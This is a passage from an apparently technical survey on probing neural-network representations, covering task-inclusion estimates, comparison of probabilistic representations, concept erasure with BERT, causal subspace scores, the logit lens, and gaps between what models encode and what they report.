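Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, use the same quantity to estimate whether one task includes another. They fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks, run all the copies on the same texts and measure how well each copy's vectors predict the others'. They count task U as including task V if the vectors from U's copy predict those from V's copy better than the reverse.

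They first tried three synthetic tasks on sequences of symbols. "First" asks whether a given symbol matches the start of the sequence, "Last" asks whether another matches the end, and "Both" requires both answers. "Both" clearly includes the other two. The table gives the information sufficiency from the model in each row to the model in each column:

| From | To First | To Both | To Last |
|---|---|---|---|
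| First | 0.736 | 0.236 | 0.130 |
| Both | 0.188 | 0.842 | 0.175 |
| Last | 0.123 | 0.223 | 0.715 |

The rule gives the wrong answer here. "First" predicts "Both" with a value of 0.236, but "Both" predicts "First" with only 0.188, so "First" would appear to include "Both". Fosse and colleagues explain that the vectors for "Both" have higher entropy, which leaves more for any other model to predict. This may not be the whole explanation, because dividing each value by how well the target predicts itself still gives 0.28 for "First" predicting "Both" and 0.26 for the reverse.

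Comparisons within a column avoid the problem because they share a target. "Both" predicts "First" better than "Last" does, and predicts "Last" better than "First" does, as it should.

They then fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on five language tasks, using news documents. They averaged the results over layers 10 to 15, where the fine-tuned models differed most from the originals. Summarisation appeared to include the most, followed by finding expressions with the same referent, then recognising names. Finding subjects and finding who did what to whom tied for last. This is close to the order linguists would expect. But the ranking relies on comparing the two directions, the step that failed on the synthetic tasks, so it is only weak evidence of inclusion.

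### Representations that are distributions

Some networks represent an input by a probability distribution instead of a single vector. A *variational autoencoder*, for example, turns an image into a bell curve for each entry of a vector, then draws a random vector from those curves. Because this randomness is part of the model, the vector carries a finite amount of information about the input without added bins or further noise.

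Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2025), in *Comparing the Information Content of Probabilistic Representation Spaces*, compare such models by adapting two measures for comparing ways of sorting data into clusters. One is normalised mutual information, the same ratio of shared information to entropies as in the interconcept leakage score. With noisy representations, the entropies include random variation that carries no information about the input, so even two identical models would score below 1. Murphy and colleagues replace each entropy with the information shared by two independent draws, $U$ and $U'$, from the same model:

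$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}}$$

Suppose a model transmits a balanced yes/no property of its input with a 10% error rate. Two independent draws for the same input agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of information, while each has an entropy of 1 bit. Comparing the model with an identical copy gives 0.32 under the old formula and 1 under the new one.

The other measure, the *variation of information*, is a difference instead of a ratio:

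$$\text{VI}(U,V) = I(U;U') + I(V;V') - 2\,I(U;V)$$

It is zero for identical models. The ratio becomes unreliable when a model carries little information, because the denominator is then close to zero. For individual entries, however, Murphy and colleagues found the ratio better at detecting matches.

One study compared autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. Early in training, the models' information diverged at about the point where its total amount rose sharply. After that, all of them came to hold nearly the same information, but how they divided it among entries depended on the training settings. With weak regularisation on images of simple shapes, few entries matched across 50 models, while with stronger regularisation the same entries for position and size appeared repeatedly.

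A fast version of the method compares the overlap between the distributions for each pair of inputs in a sample. It cannot measure more than the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 images, so models that carry 12 and 14 bits could look the same. A slower estimate over the whole dataset avoids this limit. Another problem is that if every model distinguishes every image, they all carry the full entropy of the dataset, and comparing their totals doesn't show how they organise the images.

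### False differences between models

Models often split text into tokens differently, so their bits per token are not directly comparable. If one model divides a sentence into 12 tokens and another into 15, an estimate of 0.5 bits per token means 6 bits for the sentence in the first model and 7.5 in the second. Labels that consist of token IDs, as in the comparison of 47 language models, also change with the vocabulary. Labeling whole words and reporting bits per word is safer. In a left-to-right model, the vector of a word's last token is a better choice than those of its earlier tokens, which do not depend on the whole word.

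A poorly trained stitcher can make two equivalent models look different. One check is to stitch a model into itself at the same layer. Leaving the vector unchanged is then a perfect solution, so any extra loss comes from training the stitcher. A second check is to stitch together two copies of a model trained from different random weights. A difference between two designs means little if it's no larger than the difference between two such copies.

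Reporting each model's best layer favours deeper models, since the highest of 80 noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest of 12 even if all the layers are equally informative. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its score on the test set.

Profiles over training need a common scale as well. Two models at step 10,000 may have processed very different amounts of text if their batch sizes differ, so the horizontal axis should show tokens processed. If one model still appears to learn a concept earlier, the researcher should check that the gap is wider than the spacing between checkpoints.

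## Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe shows what information can be extracted from a representation, but the rest of the network may not use that information. Suppose one entry of a bird classifier's representation vector records the colour of the sky, and the output layer multiplies that entry by zero. A probe could read the sky's colour perfectly, but changing the entry would not change the predicted species.

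Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced a similar case with real text. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

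Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the same probe was right only about 63% of the time, but varying the tense in the training data still made little difference. In a simpler test, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. Probes identified the strings containing a "c" with accuracy well above chance. They did worse on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant details.

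### Removing a concept

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it from the vectors and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the last layer of BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the directions that this classifier ignores, which removes everything it relied on.
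3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the experiment also included a control that removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, partly because the words were visible in its input.

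| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
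| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions probably depend on it. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could find it easily. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers.

The result for phrase boundaries is less clear when BERT predicts hidden words, as it did in training. Removing information about the boundaries then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points from 57.7%, while random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. BERT may therefore make slight use of this information.

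Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much harm removing a property did. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but *Probing via Prompting* used a different method and also found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to a property's importance. It removed a property from GPT-2 by discarding 96 of the model's 144 attention heads, including those most important for that property, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

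### Incomplete and excessive erasure

If an erasure is incomplete, unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model ignores the property. The projection method removes only what linear classifiers can find. In the exclusive-or example, a linear classifier is already at chance, so the method would remove nothing, and the output would stay the same even if a later layer depended on the label. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use information if a probe for it performs at chance holds only if the later layers can extract no more information than the probe can. Ravichander and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns to defeat a classifier, but it did not fully suppress the properties they targeted.

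If an erasure removes too much information, a change in behaviour doesn't show that the model used the erased property. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions for dependency labels left only 30. Removing 738 random directions reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words to 4.7%, the same as removing the dependency-label directions, so the test gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to predict those words.

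A second control restores the true labels as extra inputs and retrains the output layer. If the erasure removed only the property, accuracy should recover. With visible words, it recovered to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for dependency labels. With hidden words, it recovered to 20% for dependency labels, compared with 57% before the erasure, so the erasure must have removed much other information too.

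The most convincing evidence that a model doesn't use a property is that its output stays the same even when the erasure removes more than that property. Showing that the model does use the property requires an erasure that removes little else, which is harder because concepts are correlated with other features.

### Concept information in the model's own predictions

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a measure that accounts for such correlations and needs no trained probe. Their concepts are properties of the next word, such as whether a verb is singular ("walks") or plural ("walk"). They generate text from the language model and record how often each concept value $c$ follows a context with vector $z$. These frequencies give the mutual information $I(Z;C)$ under the model's own distribution.

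They then ask how much of this information lies in a particular *subspace*, a set of directions in the space of vectors. Every vector is the sum of a component inside the subspace, $Z_\parallel$, and a component at right angles to it, $Z_\perp$. If the subspace encodes the concept, one might expect $Z_\perp$ to carry no information about it.

That expectation is wrong. Suppose a model produces only two words, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One direction of its vectors encodes whether the word is singular or plural, and another encodes whether the verb is "go" or "walk". Knowing the verb is enough to tell whether the word is singular or plural, so the second direction carries all 0.88 bits of the concept's entropy. Erasing those bits would also erase the choice of verb.

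The solution is to recombine components from different contexts as if they were independent:

$$q(z_\parallel, z_\perp) = p(z_\parallel)\,p(z_\perp)$$

The model's output layer then assigns probabilities to the next word for each recombined vector. Guerner and colleagues call this distribution *counterfactual* because many of the combinations would never occur in the model's own text. In the example, both verbs now occur with the singular component 70% of the time, so knowing the verb gives 0 bits about the number, and the number direction carries all 0.88 bits. The concept value comes from the word the model predicts, so a feature that doesn't affect the predictions is measured as carrying no information about the concept.

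They use the counterfactual information, $I_q$, to define four scores. With $W$ for the next word, they are:

- *Erasure*, $1 - I_q(Z_\perp;C)/I(Z;C)$, is high if little concept information remains outside the subspace.
- *Encapsulation*, $I_q(Z_\parallel;C)/I(Z;C)$, is high if the subspace holds most of the concept information.
- *Containment*, $1 - I_q(Z_\parallel;W \mid C)/I(Z;W \mid C)$, is high if the subspace holds little else about the next word.
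- *Stability*, $I_q(Z_\perp;W \mid C)/I(Z;W \mid C)$, is high if the other directions keep that remaining information.

An ideal subspace would score 1 on all four. They tested subspaces of one dimension, which they found with an existing erasure method called LEACE. The mean covers these concepts and the sentiment of restaurant reviews about food, service, noise and ambiance:

| Score | Verb number, GPT-2 large | Verb number, Llama 2 7B | French gender, French GPT-2 | Mean |
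|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In GPT-2 large, a single direction held about half of the information about verb number, and the other directions held 22%. Neither component alone accounts for the remaining quarter. The ratios can exceed 1 because the numerator and denominator come from different distributions. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the scores fell short because correlated features had distorted LEACE's results or because the models encode the concepts non-linearly.

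They also tried to control the model by replacing a vector's concept component with one from a context that called for the other value. For verb number, this made both models prefer the intended form almost as often as they normally choose the correct one. The researchers attribute the method's failure on French gender to a weaker model. The success with verb number is stronger evidence of use than any probe score, because changing that one direction changed the prediction as intended. However, both the scores and this test depend on how the model treats vectors it would never normally compute.

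### Decodable and used information, layer by layer

Dai and colleagues, whose linear probes predict the next token in solutions to mathematics problems, compare what a probe can decode at each layer with what the model's own output matrix can read. They pass the layer's vector straight to the final normalisation step and the output matrix, skipping the layers in between. This technique is called the *logit lens*. With $\mathcal{L}$ for average log loss, their three scores at layer $\ell$ are

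$$D(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{constant}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\ell) \qquad U(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{constant}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}(\ell)$$

$$G(\ell) = D(\ell) - U(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}(\ell) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(\ell)$$

$D$ is the decodable information, $U$ is what they call used information, and $G$ is the gap. If the constant predictor has a loss of 6 bits, the probe 4 bits and the lens 5 bits, then $D$ is 2 bits, while $U$ and $G$ are 1 bit each.

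In the original Tulu2-7B, $U$ started below zero, so the output matrix did worse than constant predictions in the early layers. $U$ then rose with depth, and the gap narrowed. Dai and colleagues point out that part of the early gap arises because early layers encode information along different directions from those the output matrix reads. Later layers may still depend on that information, so "used" is a misleading name for $U$, which measures what the output matrix could read if the model stopped at a given layer.

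The gap also depends on the lens. With a *tuned lens*, which trains a map from each layer to the model's final predictions, $U$ exceeded $D$ at every layer, so the gap became negative. The researchers rejected this lens because the trained map performs some of the later layers' computation.

The evidence comes mainly from changes in the scores after further training. $D$ hardly moved, as the earlier results showed, while $U$ changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 bits per token. $U$ fell most with two reinforcement-learning methods that test whether a model has seen a text before by rewarding it for reconstructing the text. With one of them, $U$ at the final layer fell less for problems in the training data than for other problems, and the difference was 0.26 bits on one problem set and 0.29 on the other. $D$ showed no comparable difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions raised both scores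 for the training problems relative to the others.

To get causal evidence, the researchers swapped vectors between the original model and the trained one at a chosen layer. The difference between the two groups of problems emerged after layer 8 and, on one problem set, before layer 20.

Another experiment shows that $U$ can miss changes in accuracy. When Qwen2-7B was trained with rewards that depended almost entirely on whether its final answers were correct, its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems but fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out problems. Yet the change in $U$ in the deep layers differed by only about 0.04 bits between the training and held-out problems. $U$ measures how well the output matrix predicts one reference solution, and a model can get better at reaching the answer without making that particular text more likely.

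### What a model represents and what it reports

A researcher can also ask a language model for the information and compare its answers with a probe's. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this for their three levels of emphasis. The linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B labeled 66.7% of words correctly. When they asked the same model to label the words, it got 58.6% right. With 500 examples in the prompt, it got 62.0% right, the same score as choosing each word's most common level.

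To test whether the model simply puts the cut-offs between levels in the wrong places, the researchers fitted a correction to its answer probabilities, which raised accuracy only to 62.3%. Asking the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help either. In the test within single words, where the cut-offs do not matter, the model's answers with 500 examples had an average AUC of 0.63, against 0.69 for the probe and 0.52 without context. The answers did use context, but their gain over the no-context AUC was only about two-thirds of the probe's.

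One reason may be that the probe learned what "emphasis" means in this dataset from over 100,000 labelled sentences, whose labels reflect one reader's voice. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model's answers instead reflect a plausible reading of the sentence. GPT-4o, for example, gave the last word the highest level 81% of the time, compared with 32% in the recordings.

The gap was much larger for Qwen2-Audio, which processes speech. A linear probe on its language-model layers was right 74.4% of the time, but the instruction-tuned version answered correctly for only 39.2% of words, fewer than if it had always chosen the most common level. When allowed to answer freely on 20 test sentences, it mostly repeated the words without labelling them. This suggests it could not do the task as posed, so its score is a poor measure of how much it could report.

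Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, put the information into the model themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to report. For each of nine concepts, such as cats, love and programming, they computed a direction that steers Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards talking about it. They added this direction to the middle layers while the model processed the first part of a conversation. They then stopped adding it and asked the model to identify the injected concept by choosing a number from a shuffled list.

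They read the probability of each number with the logit lens at layer 62 of 64 and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the named one. The maximum for nine equally common concepts is 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. A prompt that described the injection plainly gave 0.61 bits. Adding a document that explained how a model might notice such changes raised this to 1.05 bits.

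Measuring in bits corrects for the lens's bias toward certain answers. With that document, the lens output "programming" 99.7% of the time when programming was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time overall.

The model's answer to a user doesn't carry the full 1.66 bits, because the signal dropped sharply in the last layers. When the researchers asked the model whether they had injected anything, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3% without the document, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with it.

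The highest figure comes from picking the best prompt, and two larger models reached at most 0.92 and 1.19 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readings show only that the effect of an injection persists, not that the model recognises it. The concepts were easiest to identify with prompts under which the model could not tell whether an injection had occurred. The experiment is good evidence that a model's answers can leave out information in its late layers, but weak evidence that the model knows about its own state.

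### Whether unused information matters

Some researchers conclude that only the information a model uses is worth measuring. They are largely right when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour. For example, a probe's accuracy cannot show that BERT chooses a word because of its part of speech; this requires a removal test or a similar intervention.

But people with access to a model's vectors can also extract information from them. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked image models questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and probed for details that the answer did not require. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer identified the object's colour, one of eight, 85% of the time. A probe on the 30 to 40 highest output scores did almost as well, at 84%. With the top 20 scores for each answer, which many commercial services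 provide, accuracy was as high as 48%, against 12% for guessing. Probes could also recover attributes that the question did not mention, such as the object's size.

If a model's representations reveal details of someone's private photograph, that person has no reason to care whether the model uses them. A developer who trains a probe to detect malicious instructions in a model's input also doesn't need the model to use the information the probe reads, as long as the probe works on new cases. But the developer should retest the probe after every update, because further training puts little pressure on the model to preserve information it does not use.

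Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on the output and layer being tested. Information about phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer hardly affected its predictions, but it may matter in earlier layers or to a classifier later trained on the vectors. To explain a model's behavior, it therefore makes sense to start with probes, which take little compute, and run removal tests only on the properties they find. If the later layers are non-linear, however, they may use information that a linear probe misses, so it makes sense to keep looking even when a linear probe finds nothing.
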